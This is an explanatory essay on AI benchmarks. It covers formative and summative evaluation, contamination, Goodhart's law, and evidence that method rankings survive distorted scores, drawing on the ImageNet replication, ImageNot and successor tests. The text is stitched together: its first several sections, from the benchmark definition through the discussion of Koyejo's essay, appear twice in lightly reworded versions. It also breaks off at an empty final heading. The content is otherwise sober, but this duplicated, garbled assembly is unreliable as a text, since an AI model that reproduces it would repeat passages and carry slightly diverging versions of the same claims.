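# Fair evaluation of AI methods when benchmarks both guide improvement and measure capability

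## What a benchmark is and the two jobs it does

A benchmark in artificial intelligence (AI) is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that people use to compare systems. The tasks may be photographs to label, exam questions to answer or bugs to fix in a computer program. Companies report benchmark scores when they announce new systems, and academic researchers often need good scores to get a paper published.

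Developers use these scores to check whether their latest change helped, while everyone else uses them to judge how capable the finished system is. These two jobs need different evidence, and much of the long disagreement over whether benchmarks work comes from treating the two jobs as one.

### A test of 1,000 questions

Suppose a tester collects 5,000 multiple-choice questions on medicine. She publishes 4,000 of them with their answers, so that anyone can use them to build a system, and keeps the other 1,000 private. She then tests two systems on the private questions. System A gets 720 right and system B gets 700.

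*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four parts of a benchmark, and this one has them all: a task (pick the right option), a split of the data into training and test sets, a scoring rule (the share of correct answers) and a public leaderboard (A ranks above B).

The split is there because a system that has seen the answers can simply recite them. There is also a statistical reason. Count 0 for each right answer and 1 for each wrong one, and average over the n test questions:

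$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here f is the system, x is a question, y is its correct answer and ℓ is the scoring rule. For A this "empirical error" is 0.28. The tester wants to know the expected error, which is the average over all the questions of this kind that she might have used. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together let her infer it from the empirical error: the test questions are independent of the system, they are random draws from a single population, and there are enough of them. With 1,000 questions, the standard error on A's score is √(0.72 × 0.28 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. A different thousand questions could easily have put A at 70% or 74%. A two-point lead over B is therefore weak evidence that A is better, though it is stronger if the two systems mostly miss the same questions, because the choice of questions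 then affects both scores similarly.

In this example, the ranking is the order of the systems, with A above B, and the levels are their scores, 72% and 70%. Levels can change while the ranking stays the same. On a harder batch of questions, both systems might lose ten points with A still ahead, and researchers have seen much the same thing happen with well-known image tests.

Reliability is how consistently a test gives the same result when repeated. The 1.4 points are one source of unreliability, and another is that a language model may answer the same question differently on a second try. Construct validity is how well a score reflects the ability that people take it to measure. A test can be very reliable and still have little construct validity. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) quotes a researcher on medical benchmarks who found that scores on multiple-choice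 questions carried over poorly to the clinic, because clinical work is not much like choosing among options.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. If A's training data included a website with 100 of the 1,000 questions, part of A's score of 720 may come from memorization. The harness is the set of prompts, tools, retries and limits that the tester puts around the model. If A gets web search and three attempts while B gets one attempt and no search, part of the gap between their scores comes from the difference in harnesses.

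A method is a way of building or improving a system, such as dropout, which switches off parts of a neural network at random during training. A model is one particular trained system, such as the network that won a famous image-recognition contest in 2012. Leaderboards mostly rank models, but researchers usually want to learn about methods. A model can win because its makers had more data or computing power, regardless of how good their method is.

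### How shared tests became the norm

The word "benchmark" came to AI from computer hardware. Hardy and colleagues trace benchmarks to buyers who had to choose among a growing range of machines, especially public bodies, which had to compare vendors thoroughly and fairly. In pattern recognition, Bill Highleyman laid out many of the principles of benchmarking in a 1959 thesis on handwritten characters, and mailed his dataset to other researchers.

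The decisive push came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the agency had spent decades funding research that promised a great deal. In 1966, for example, one group of researchers assigned students to build a significant part of a visual system in a single summer. DARPA's staff needed a way to tell whether the work they funded was making progress. In the late 1980s they adopted what became known as the Common Task Framework, which combined a concrete problem, public training data, and scoring on data the competitors had not seen. Speech recognition was one of the early areas where it was used.

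Accounts differ on how early benchmarks affected AI funding. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, credit Charles Wayne with restarting American funding in the mid-1980s by emphasising evaluation, when no other sort of programme could have got money. By contrast, Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) says that the AI of the day could not beat plain statistical approaches on DARPA's first speech benchmark, in 1987, and that this helped bring on a long shortage of funding. The two accounts can both be true, because systems built from hand-written rules lost support while statistical ones gained it.

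DARPA's tests began as a way for the agency to judge the work it had funded. They soon took on a second job, guiding improvement, because frequent, inexpensive scoring made hill-climbing possible. Hill-climbing means repeatedly changing a system and keeping the changes that raise its score.

Machine learning adopted the practice at about the same time. David Aha, then a graduate student, created an online repository of datasets, and the "dataset-as-benchmark paradigm", as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls it, became standard practice for decades. Its great success was ImageNet, a contest held from 2010 to 2017 in which systems sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. In 2012 a neural network named AlexNet beat its rivals by about 11 percentage points, and interest in neural networks grew rapidly. The best reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015.

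Today's best-known tests are for language models. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt notes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that chief executives now report to shareholders their company's result on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Since ImageNet, models have come to train on huge copies of the web, so testers no longer control, or even know, what the models have seen. A single model can also now attempt almost any task, which tempts people to read its scores as a measure of general ability.

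Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, object to that last step. They argue that a finite set of items, gathered in a particular way, cannot represent something as open-ended as "language understanding", though they do not deny that benchmarks are useful. Their title comes from a children's book featuring a museum, which likewise cannot hold everything in the world.

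### The compass and the certificate

The standard names for the two jobs, formative and summative evaluation, come from education. The philosopher Michael Scriven introduced them in a 1967 essay on judging school curricula, and the German version, *Die Methodologie der Evaluation* (Scriven, 1972), gives examples. In formative evaluation, a team that is still writing a curriculum may check whether pupils are learning to tell a prejudice from a political opinion, or whether the lessons take too much time. The team uses the findings in the next draft and keeps them inside the institution. In summative evaluation, school officials may ask whether the finished curriculum is enough better than the alternatives to justify its cost, and the findings go to outsiders.

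*Evaluation In Instructional Design* (2012) reprints Scriven's later, tighter definition of formative evaluation as evaluation "designed, done, and intended to support the process of improvement." Summative evaluation is all the rest, done for observers or decision makers who need a verdict for some purpose other than development. Clinton and Hattie (2024), in *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven's Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation*, repeat Robert Stake's example, in which the cook's tasting of the soup is formative and the guests' is summative. They think it is a mistake to speak of formative and summative *tests*, because people can interpret any test either way, just as the cook and the guests taste the same soup. AI benchmarks complicate this a little, because tuning a system against a test may make its results less reliable for summative evaluation.

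The distinction came out of Scriven's disagreement with Lee Cronbach, an educational psychologist who held that evaluation does the most good while a course is still being developed. As a counterexample, Scriven cited a set of American primary-school reading textbooks from the late 1950s that were successful but racist, and that schools dropped only after a negative summative evaluation. He also advised using different people for the two roles where possible, because evaluators who come to share a team's goals easily lose their independence.

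In 2026 the Stanford computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo applied these ideas to AI in *Compass and certificate*, which calls a benchmark a compass when it guides a search for improvements and a certificate when it has to justify trust in a system. The essay separates two questions that people tend to merge: who acts on the score (the builder or an outsider), and whether they read it as a direction or as an absolute level. A team comparing this week's model with last week's needs to know whether the score improved, while a regulator deciding whether to allow a model needs to know what its absolute score means. Problems arise in the mixed cases, as when a buyer treats first place on a leaderboard as proof that a model is fit for use, or a company releases a model because it has passed an internal threshold. Both use the score for a new purpose before anyone has gathered the evidence that purpose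 requires.

Koyejo also claims that mistakes in the two jobs usually harm different people. A builder misled by a score loses a training cycle chasing a gain that was never there. When a system that is not ready passes a summative test, the people harmed are usually users and bystanders who had no part in the measurement. A product team can run a pilot before it commits, but a regulator often cannot, and companies will optimise against whatever bar the regulator sets. Koyejo acknowledges that a builder's error can eventually reach the public, but only through a decision to release, and that some summative decisions matter little.

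Koyejo concludes from this that formative work can rely on a rough signal, "even a partly gamed one". According to Clinton and Hattie, Scriven had already called it a fallacy that formative evaluation can be less rigorous, because careless checks along the way send a project in the wrong direction. I think the two views differ because they concern different kinds of error.

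## What a benchmark is and the two jobs it does

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be photographs to label, exam questions to answer or software bugs to fix. Companies report benchmark scores when they announce new systems, and academic researchers often need good scores to get a paper published.

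People use these scores for two jobs. Developers use them to check whether their latest change helped, and everyone else uses them to judge how capable the finished system is. The two jobs need different evidence, and much of the long disagreement over whether benchmarks work comes from treating them as one.

### A test of 1,000 questions

Suppose a tester collects 5,000 multiple-choice questions on medicine. She publishes 4,000 with their answers, so that anyone can use them to build a system, and keeps back the other 1,000. She then tests two systems on those 1,000 questions. System A gets 720 right and system B gets 700.

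According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a benchmark has four parts, and this one has them all: a task (pick the right option), a split of the data into a training set and a test set, a scoring rule (the share of correct answers) and a public leaderboard, which ranks A above B.

The split is there because a system that has seen the answers can simply recite them. There is also a statistical reason. Count 0 for each right answer and 1 for each wrong one, and average over the n test questions:

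$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here f is the system, x is a question, y is its correct answer and ℓ is the scoring rule. For A this "empirical error" is 0.28. The tester wants to know the expected error, the average over all the questions of this kind that she might have used. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which she can infer it from the empirical error: the test questions are independent of the system, they are random draws from a single population, and there are enough of them. With 1,000 questions the standard error on A's score is √(0.72 × 0.28 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. Another thousand questions could easily have put A at 70% or 74%. A two-point lead over B is therefore weak evidence that A is better, though it is stronger if the two systems mostly miss the same questions, since chance differences in the questions drawn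 then affect both scores similarly.

In this example, the ranking is that A scores above B, and the levels are the scores themselves, 72% and 70%. Levels can change while the ranking stays the same. On a harder batch of questions, both systems might score ten points lower with A still ahead, and researchers have seen much the same thing happen with well-known image tests.

Reliability is how consistent a test's results are when somebody repeats it. The 1.4 points are one source of unreliability, and another is that a language model may answer the same question differently on a second try. Construct validity is how well a score reflects the ability that people take it to measure. A test can be very reliable and still have little construct validity. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) quotes a researcher on medical benchmarks who found that multiple-choice scores carried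 over poorly to clinical settings because the questions did not reflect how a clinic works.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. If 100 of the 1,000 questions were on a website that A's developer had copied, part of A's score of 720 may come from memory. The harness is the set of prompts, tools, retries and limits that the tester puts around the model. If A gets web search and three attempts while B gets one attempt without search, the difference in their scores is partly due to their harnesses.

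A method is a way of building or improving a system, such as dropout, which switches off parts of a neural network at random during training. A model is one particular trained system, such as the network that won a famous image-recognition contest in 2012. Leaderboards mostly rank models, but researchers usually want to learn about methods, and a model can win because its makers had more data or computing power, even if their method is no better.

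### How shared tests became the norm

Hardy and colleagues trace benchmarks back to buyers of computer hardware, who had to choose among a growing range of machines. Public bodies in particular had to compare vendors thoroughly and fairly. In pattern recognition, Bill Highleyman laid out many of the principles of benchmarking in a 1959 thesis on handwritten characters, and he mailed his dataset to other researchers.

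The main push for benchmarks came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the agency had spent years funding researchers who made large promises. In 1966, for example, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose research DARPA supported, assigned a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. DARPA's staff needed a way to tell whether the research was making progress, and in the late 1980s they adopted the Common Task Framework, which consists of a concrete problem, public training data, and scoring on data that the competitors have not seen. Speech recognition was one of its early uses.

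Accounts differ on what this did to the field. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, credit Charles Wayne with restarting American funding in the mid-1980s by emphasising evaluation, when no other kind of programme could have got money. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives nearly the opposite account: the AI of the time could not beat simple statistical methods on DARPA's first speech benchmark, in 1987, and this helped cause a long shortage of funding. Both accounts can be true, because researchers who wrote rules by hand lost support while those who worked with statistics gained it.

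DARPA's tests began as a way for the agency to judge what it had paid for, but researchers soon used them to improve their systems too. Frequent, easy scoring let them hill-climb, which means changing a system over and over and keeping the changes that raise its score.

Machine learning researchers adopted the practice at about the same time. David Aha, then a graduate student, created an online repository of datasets. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes a "dataset-as-benchmark paradigm", which became standard practice for decades. Its great success was ImageNet, a contest held from 2010 to 2017 in which systems sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. In 2012 a neural network named AlexNet beat its rivals by about 11 percentage points, and interest in neural networks grew rapidly. Reported error rates fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015.

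Today's best-known tests are for language models. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt notes that chief executives now tell shareholders their company's result on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Since ImageNet, models have come to be trained on huge copies of the web, so testers no longer control, or even know, what data they were trained on. A single model can also now attempt almost any task, which tempts people to read its scores as a measure of general ability.

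Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) had already objected to that reading in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. They argue that a finite set of particular items, gathered in a particular way, cannot stand for something as open-ended as "language understanding", just as the museum in the children's book behind their title cannot hold everything in the world. They do not deny that benchmarks are useful.

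### The compass and the certificate

The standard names for the two jobs, formative and summative evaluation, come from a 1967 essay on judging school curricula. Its German version, *Die Methodologie der Evaluation* (Scriven, 1972), gives examples of both. In formative evaluation, a team that is still writing a curriculum may check whether pupils are learning to tell a prejudice from a political opinion, or whether the lessons take too much time. The findings stay inside the institution and go into the next draft. In summative evaluation, school officials may ask whether the finished curriculum is enough better than the alternatives to justify its cost, and the findings go to outsiders.

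The philosopher Michael Scriven later tightened the wording. Formative evaluation, in his definition as reprinted in *Evaluation In Instructional Design* (2012), is evaluation "designed, done, and intended to support the process of improvement". Summative evaluation is all the rest, for observers or decision makers who need a verdict for some purpose other than development. Clinton and Hattie (2024), in *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven's Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation*, repeat Robert Stake's analogy that tasting soup is formative when the cook does it and summative when the guests do. The soup is the same in both cases, so they think it a mistake to call tests themselves formative or summative, since people can interpret the results of any test either way. AI benchmarks complicate this a little, because tuning a system against a test may make the test less reliable for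 summative evaluation.

The distinction came out of Scriven's argument with Lee Cronbach, an educational psychologist who held that evaluation does the most good while a course is still taking shape. As a counterexample, Scriven cited a set of primary-school books from the late 1950s that were successful but racist. It took a negative summative evaluation to get them out of schools. He also advised using different people for the two roles where possible, because evaluators who come to share a team's goals easily lose their independence.

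*Compass and certificate*, a 2026 essay by the Stanford computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo, applies these ideas to AI. It calls a benchmark a compass when it guides a search for improvements, and a certificate when it has to justify trust in a system. The essay separates two questions that people tend to merge: who acts on the score (the builder or an outsider), and whether they read it as a direction or as an absolute level. A team comparing this week's model with last week's needs a direction, while a regulator deciding whether to allow a model needs a meaningful absolute level. Problems arise in mixed cases, such as when a buyer treats first place on a leaderboard as proof that a model is fit for use, because nobody has gathered the evidence that this new use of the score requires.

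Koyejo also claims that mistakes in the two uses of a benchmark harm different people. A builder who misreads a score pursues an improvement that isn't real and wastes a training cycle. When a system that is not ready passes a summative test, the harm usually falls on people who had no part in the measurement. A product team can at least run a pilot before it commits, but a regulator often cannot, and companies will optimise against whatever threshold the regulator sets. Koyejo acknowledges that a builder's error can eventually reach the public, though only through a decision to release, and that some summative decisions matter little.

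Koyejo concludes that formative work can rely on a rough signal, "even a partly gamed one". According to Clinton and Hattie, however, Scriven considered it a fallacy that formative evaluation may be less rigorous than summative evaluation, because careless checks along the way send a project off course. Random noise is tolerable during development, since a builder can test again, but a score that is always wrong in the same direction will skew hundreds of small decisions. Koyejo more or less grants this, with a warning about magnetised compasses. The claim that a builder's errors stay with the builder also fits a company better than a research field, where other groups may spend years on a published gain that was never real.

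### What practitioners do with the scores

In September 2024, Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or decided against using them. Eight worked in research, eight in product development or investment, and three in policy. Koyejo is a co-author of the interview paper, so it is not independent of the essay.

All 19 people used benchmarks to compare models. A bad score was more likely to stop a model than a good score was to get it released, and one research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" to a project. A higher score was generally enough in academic research, but not in product and policy work. One software developer had never seen anyone launch or hold back a product because of a benchmark. A policy researcher said the job required knowing what systems can do in absolute terms, whereas benchmarks mostly show which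 system is better.

An engineer who builds tests for industry gave the example of a legal benchmark on which every model scores between 70% and 80%. A firm can't tell from the ranking whether to rely on these models or wait for 95%, or how the answer would change if human lawyers scored 60%. Cronbach and Scriven disagreed about a similar question. Phillips (2018) recounts in *The Many Functions of Evaluation in Education* that Cronbach wanted evaluators to inform a programme's stakeholders and leave the verdict to them, which Scriven considered an evasion. Anyone who publishes a leaderboard without interpreting the scores follows Cronbach's approach, perhaps unintentionally, by leaving the verdict to readers.

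Another engineer compared benchmark scores to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but poor for comparing the health of two people. This view is stricter than the study's main finding because it implies that scores are useful for comparing versions of one model but less trustworthy for comparing different models, which is what leaderboards are for.

The study is small, relies on self-reports, and includes few people who had given up on benchmarks. It is good evidence of how practitioners reason about scores, but a weak basis for estimating how common that reasoning is.

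One interviewee, who builds safety tests inside a company, refuses to summarise his results in a single number. Developers want one to optimise, he said, "but then there's Goodhart's law". The law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In the medical test example, suppose B's developer wants to overtake A and drills B on thousands of other four-option medical questions. This is called training on the test task, which means preparing a model for the kind of task a benchmark contains without using its test questions. B's score rises by three points, but the score tracked medical skill only while nobody was working on the score itself, so B may be no more useful to a doctor than before.

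We need evidence to determine how strongly the law affects a given benchmark. As Hardt points out in a Max Planck Institute essay, researchers put test sets on the internet and competed over them for years, although statistical theory required keeping them locked away. By that theory benchmarks should have failed, but the field advanced.

### Three meanings of "fair"

People who call an evaluation unfair can mean different things. Often they mean that it treats the things it compares unequally. Everything compared should face the same questions, scoring rule and harness. When the comparison is between methods, the new method and the baseline (the existing method it is compared against) should also have the same tuning budget, which is the number of settings tried, or the amount of computing used, to find each one's best configuration.

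Equal treatment does not guarantee an equal chance to show an ability. Suppose the scoring program accepts only a single letter, and B, which can answer the medical questions correctly, tends to reply in a full sentence. The tester has treated both systems alike but marked B down for the format of its answers. Differences in preparation cause the same problem. Hardt asks whether you would prefer a worse student who was better prepared for the exam or a better student who was less prepared. Anyone who prefers the better student has to adjust for preparation, and Hardt proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before the test.

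Fairness can also mean drawing a conclusion no stronger than the evidence. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of the inference drawn from a score, while others treat it as a property of the test. Any such inference requires assumptions beyond the score, and larger conclusions require more of them. The tester can infer from A's 720 correct answers that A would do about as well on more questions of the same kind, if the three statistical conditions hold. To say that A would do well on other medical tests, she needs results from other tests. To say that A is good at medicine, she needs an argument that questions like hers capture what medicine demands. Before a hospital uses A, somebody also has to ask what harm its errors would do and to which patients. A tester could treat A and B identically, give each every chance to do its best, and still be unfair to those patients by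 announcing that A is ready for hospital use.

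## Why rankings can be right when scores are wrong

A researcher choosing between two training methods does not need accurate scores, because if both scores are ten points too high, the better method still ranks first. *On Evaluating Methods vs. Evaluating Models* (Salaudeen, Dorner and Hase, 2025) separates two uses of a dataset that people often confuse. Evaluating methods means comparing algorithms under controlled conditions, for instance by training both on the same data with the same amount of computing. Evaluating a model means assessing what one fixed system can do, however it was built. Comparing methods mainly requires a correct ranking, while assessing a model requires an accurate score. Contamination can bias that score, as can a mismatch between the test and the task people care about.

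Salaudeen's lecture *What Benchmarks Really Measure* describes how AI research moved from using benchmarks to rank methods towards using them to measure capability. Researchers used to develop an algorithm, train it from scratch for a single task and ask whether it beat other algorithms at that task. Later they took an already trained model, trained it further on a new task and asked whether it made a good foundation. Now they prompt one frozen model on many tasks and ask whether it is a general-purpose reasoner. To answer that last question, they need scores that are meaningful in themselves, but benchmarks earned their reputation by ranking methods.

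### Distortions that cancel

Write each observed score s as a true quality q plus a distortion d:

$$s_A = q_A + d_A, \qquad s_B = q_B + d_B$$

True quality is the score a method would get on a perfect test of the ability in question. The distortion is everything else that moves the score, such as leaked questions, wrong labels or an unusually easy batch of items. Subtracting one score from the other gives

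$$s_A - s_B = (q_A - q_B) + (d_A - d_B)$$

If both methods have the same distortion, the second bracket is zero and the observed gap equals the true gap.

Suppose the true scores of methods A and B are 62 and 58. A researcher trains both on a web crawl that contains some of the test questions, and the leak adds 10 points to each score. The observed scores of 72 and 68 are both wrong, but A still leads by the correct four points. Now suppose that only B's training data contained the leak, and that it added 7 points. The observed scores are then 62 and 65, so B wrongly appears to be three points better. The ranking reverses when the leak adds more to B's score than to A's and the difference exceeds the true gap, so methods with similar true scores are the easiest to rank wrongly.

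A benchmark can measure capability wrongly and still rank methods correctly, or the reverse. Suppose a regulator requires a score of 70. If the leak inflates both methods' scores by 10 points, A passes with a score of 72 despite a true quality of 62, but a researcher can still tell which method is better. If the leak inflates only B's score, A's score of 62 is accurate, but B wrongly appears to be better. Adding questions would not help in either case, because a larger test reduces sampling error but not the distortion from the leak.

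A shared distortion preserves the order of models as long as every observed score rises with true quality along the same curve, even if the distortion isn't a fixed number of points. If 30% of a test's labels are wrong at random, a model that is truly right on 80% of the items will score about 56%, and one that is right on 70% will score about 49%. The better model still ranks first, but its lead shrinks from ten points to seven. It is therefore safer to claim that one model is better than another than to claim by how many points.

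Salaudeen and colleagues also use simple formulations and synthetic experiments to argue that distortions do not change how methods rank if they do not depend on the model. Confusing the two uses of a dataset, they argue, can reverse the ranking and misrepresent what models can do. In the lecture, Salaudeen says that "model-independent permutations preserve method rankings", and adds that arbitrary changes to a test can move absolute scores by arbitrary amounts.

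This is why the controlled conditions matter. When one experimenter trains both methods on the same data, any test items that leaked into that data reach both. When two companies each train a model on data they chose themselves, outsiders can't tell whether the scores are distorted equally, and Salaudeen concedes that they know too little about today's models to infer much about methods from the models' rankings. Even under controlled conditions, a ranking can be wrong, because a method that memorises its training data more readily will gain more from the same leak.

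### New photographs for old tests

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known experiment on whether distortions in real benchmarks are mostly shared. Researchers had by then spent almost ten years tuning models to compete on the same images from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes. If that tuning had fitted the models to those particular images, the latest models should have lost the most accuracy on new ones.

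The team followed the original recipes as closely as it could. For CIFAR-10, it drew 2,000 images from the same larger collection as the originals, and two graduate students on the team did the labelling that students had done in the 2000s. For ImageNet, it took 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr around the same time as the originals and paid crowd workers to pick out the ones that showed the named object, using the original instructions. It then tested models from a decade of research, including some that predate modern neural networks.

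Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Chance cannot explain falls of that size, since 10,000 images pin a score down to within about one point either way. By the more lenient measure that gives a model five guesses per image, the best ImageNet model fell from 96% to 90%, which cancels roughly five years of progress. The ranking, however, hardly changed. These are some of the ImageNet results:

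| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The changes in order among the top models matter because first place gets the most attention on a leaderboard. PNASNet originally led NASNet by 0.4 points, which was within the margin of error, and on the new images the two models tied to the first decimal place. The experiment supports trusting rankings only where the gaps between models are wide.

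A straight line predicts the new ImageNet scores well from the old ones:

$$\text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2$$

A model at 80% on the old test should get about 68.6% on the new one, and a model at 70% about 57.5%, so the ten-point gap becomes 11.1 points. On CIFAR-10 the slope is steeper still, at 1.69. The later, better models therefore lost less than the earlier ones, the opposite of what overfitting to the old test should have produced. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder, though they cannot rule out that years of reuse had raised every model's old score by the same amount. Such a shared distortion would leave the rankings unchanged, so it could not be detected from them.

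The researchers also built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of photographs, all with correct labels. The versions differed only in how readily crowd workers had picked the images. Average scores fell by 11.8 points in the version that matched the original test most closely, and by 3.2 points in a version where at least 70% of workers had picked each image. In the third version, made up of the most frequently picked images, they rose by 2.1 points. Most leaderboard readers never hear about this choice of images, yet it moved average scores by about 14 points. That is as large as the whole spread among the neural networks tested, leaving out AlexNet and those that scored the same. In all three versions, the models' new scores still followed a straight line when plotted against their old ones.

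To illustrate how the order could survive such swings, Recht and colleagues offer a small mathematical model. Each image has a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill s. The chance that the classifier gets the image right is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. If the difficulties in a test are themselves normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the classifier's accuracy works out as

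$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

When σ = 1, two classifiers with skills of 1.0 and 0.8 score 76% and 71% on a test with mean difficulty μ = 0, but 64% and 58% on a test with μ = 0.5. The more skilled classifier scores higher for any values of μ and σ.

The team does not present this as the true explanation, and the result depends on a strong assumption, that an image which is hard for one classifier is hard for all of them. Image classifiers of the 2010s nearly met this assumption, perhaps because they trained on the same photographs and made many of the same mistakes. It does not hold for people. In a small check on CIFAR-10, the new images that were hardest for the models made no significant difference to human accuracy. A comparison between models and people could therefore change from one version of the test to the next, even if the models' ranking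 stayed the same. Claims that a classifier had reached "human-level" accuracy depended on that comparison.

### A dataset built to be unlike ImageNet

The 2019 experiment took models already trained on ImageNet or CIFAR-10 and tested them on near copies of the original test sets, so strictly speaking it is evidence about fixed models. Testing whether the *methods* keep their order requires retraining them on different data. *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) did this with a dataset designed to match ImageNet in size but otherwise resemble it as little as possible.

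ImageNot has 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each. Its classes are deliberately arbitrary (two are "cleats" and "batter"), and none appears in ImageNet, whose classes overlap heavily and include 147 kinds of dog. The images come from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned images crawled from the web. A language model that was not trained on ImageNet compared the captions with dictionary definitions of the classes, and ImageNot uses the images whose captions matched best. No person checked the labels, so many are wrong.

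Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known network designs on ImageNot from scratch, from AlexNet to recent ones such as the Vision Transformer. They knew what ranking they were looking for, so they could have kept adjusting settings until the results matched it. To prevent this, they decided in advance which few settings they could tune, gave every design the same tuning budget, and allowed themselves to widen the search only if a design failed to train at all.

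All nine designs ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet, though their accuracies were very different, ranging from 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from roughly 40% to 60% on ImageNot. Relative progress was similar, with the best design scoring about one and a half times as high as AlexNet on each dataset. Salaudeen and Hardt infer that the field could have made much the same advances if it had competed on ImageNot instead. They also suggest that clean labels matter less for ranking than people assume, provided the errors are unbiased.

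This is stronger evidence than the near copies gave, but the inference about history goes slightly beyond it. The nine designs had already succeeded on ImageNet. The experiment shows that ImageNot would have put them in the same order, but not whether some other design, abandoned because it did badly on ImageNet, would have ranked higher on ImageNot. Salaudeen and Hardt acknowledge that their light tuning may not have found the best configuration of each design. They also note that an earlier study by Kornblith and colleagues, which retrained networks on other datasets too, found that rankings did not carry over cleanly to some small, older ones, although the correlation with ImageNet was still strong. Finally, they warn against extending the result to benchmarks used to measure what a model can do.

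Treating a win on ImageNet as progress in image classification takes two inferences. Freiesleben and Zezulka call the first, from ImageNet to other sets of images, an "extrapolation inference", and the second, from those sets to image classification as such, a "conceptualization inference". Models rank in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet, which is good evidence for the extrapolation, at least for rankings on large datasets. Rankings can't settle the conceptualization inference, which needs an argument about what image classification is.

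*Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) reports a similar result in medicine. The study compared algorithms on clinically meaningful prediction tasks and on randomly generated ones. The algorithms ranked in largely the same order on both, even though random tasks have almost no construct validity. The order also stayed largely the same across datasets, but the paper calls this finding preliminary because the study used only two. The paper recommends random tasks as a low-effort first pass for researchers and clinical tasks for decisions about particular uses.

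### Paraphrased questions and successor tests

Most of this evidence concerns systems built for one narrow kind of task. *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities* (Paul, 2026) makes a falsifiable prediction about more recent benchmarks. The ranking should hold if a new version of a test changes only the surface of the tasks, but scores should collapse if it changes their structure.

Rewording a question is a change of the first kind. Across 264,761 paraphrased questions, Paul found that rankings within a group of models agreed with the original rankings at a Kendall's τ above 0.9. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings agree on the order of every pair of models and −1 when they disagree on every pair. If there are no ties, 0.9 means they agree on 95% of pairs.

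For the second kind, Paul uses successor tests, which benchmark makers publish when models have become too good at the original. ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles in which a system must work out a rule from a few coloured grids. Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, uses interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. Paul reports scores of 84.6% on the old test and 0.37% on the new one. In SWE-bench Verified, systems must fix real software faults, and SWE-bench Pro uses harder problems of the same kind. Scores fell from 93.9% to 77.8% between those two tests, but the ranking held.

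The SWE-bench result shows that the two halves of the prediction are only loosely connected, because the first is about rankings and the second is about levels. Both can hold for a single test, as when scores on SWE-bench Pro dropped by 16 points and the models stayed in order. The ARC-AGI figures are much weaker evidence about order, because when scores are near zero, a few lucky successes can decide which model comes first. The drop also can't all be attributed to inflation in the old score, since a game that a player must explore requires abilities that a printed puzzle does not. The figures do establish that nobody could have inferred a general ability to handle unfamiliar problems from the 84.6%.

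They also cover only the models available at the time. Developers have released stronger models since, so 0.37% doesn't indicate what current ones can do on ARC-AGI-3. The makers of leading models have also moved their public reporting to harder tests. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), recent reports favour ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI-3 and two sets of expert-level questions, and the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 published no scores for MMLU or for MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Indian models post their strongest results on those two older tests. A ranking based on MMLU alone would therefore leave out some of the strongest models, and would be misleading even if every score in it were correct.

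Models with identical scores can also differ in robustness. Paul introduces a "Robustness Ratio", which measures how much rewording affects a model, and reports a roughly 40-fold difference in it between two models that both scored 100% and would therefore tie on a leaderboard.

### What benchmarks export, and when the order breaks

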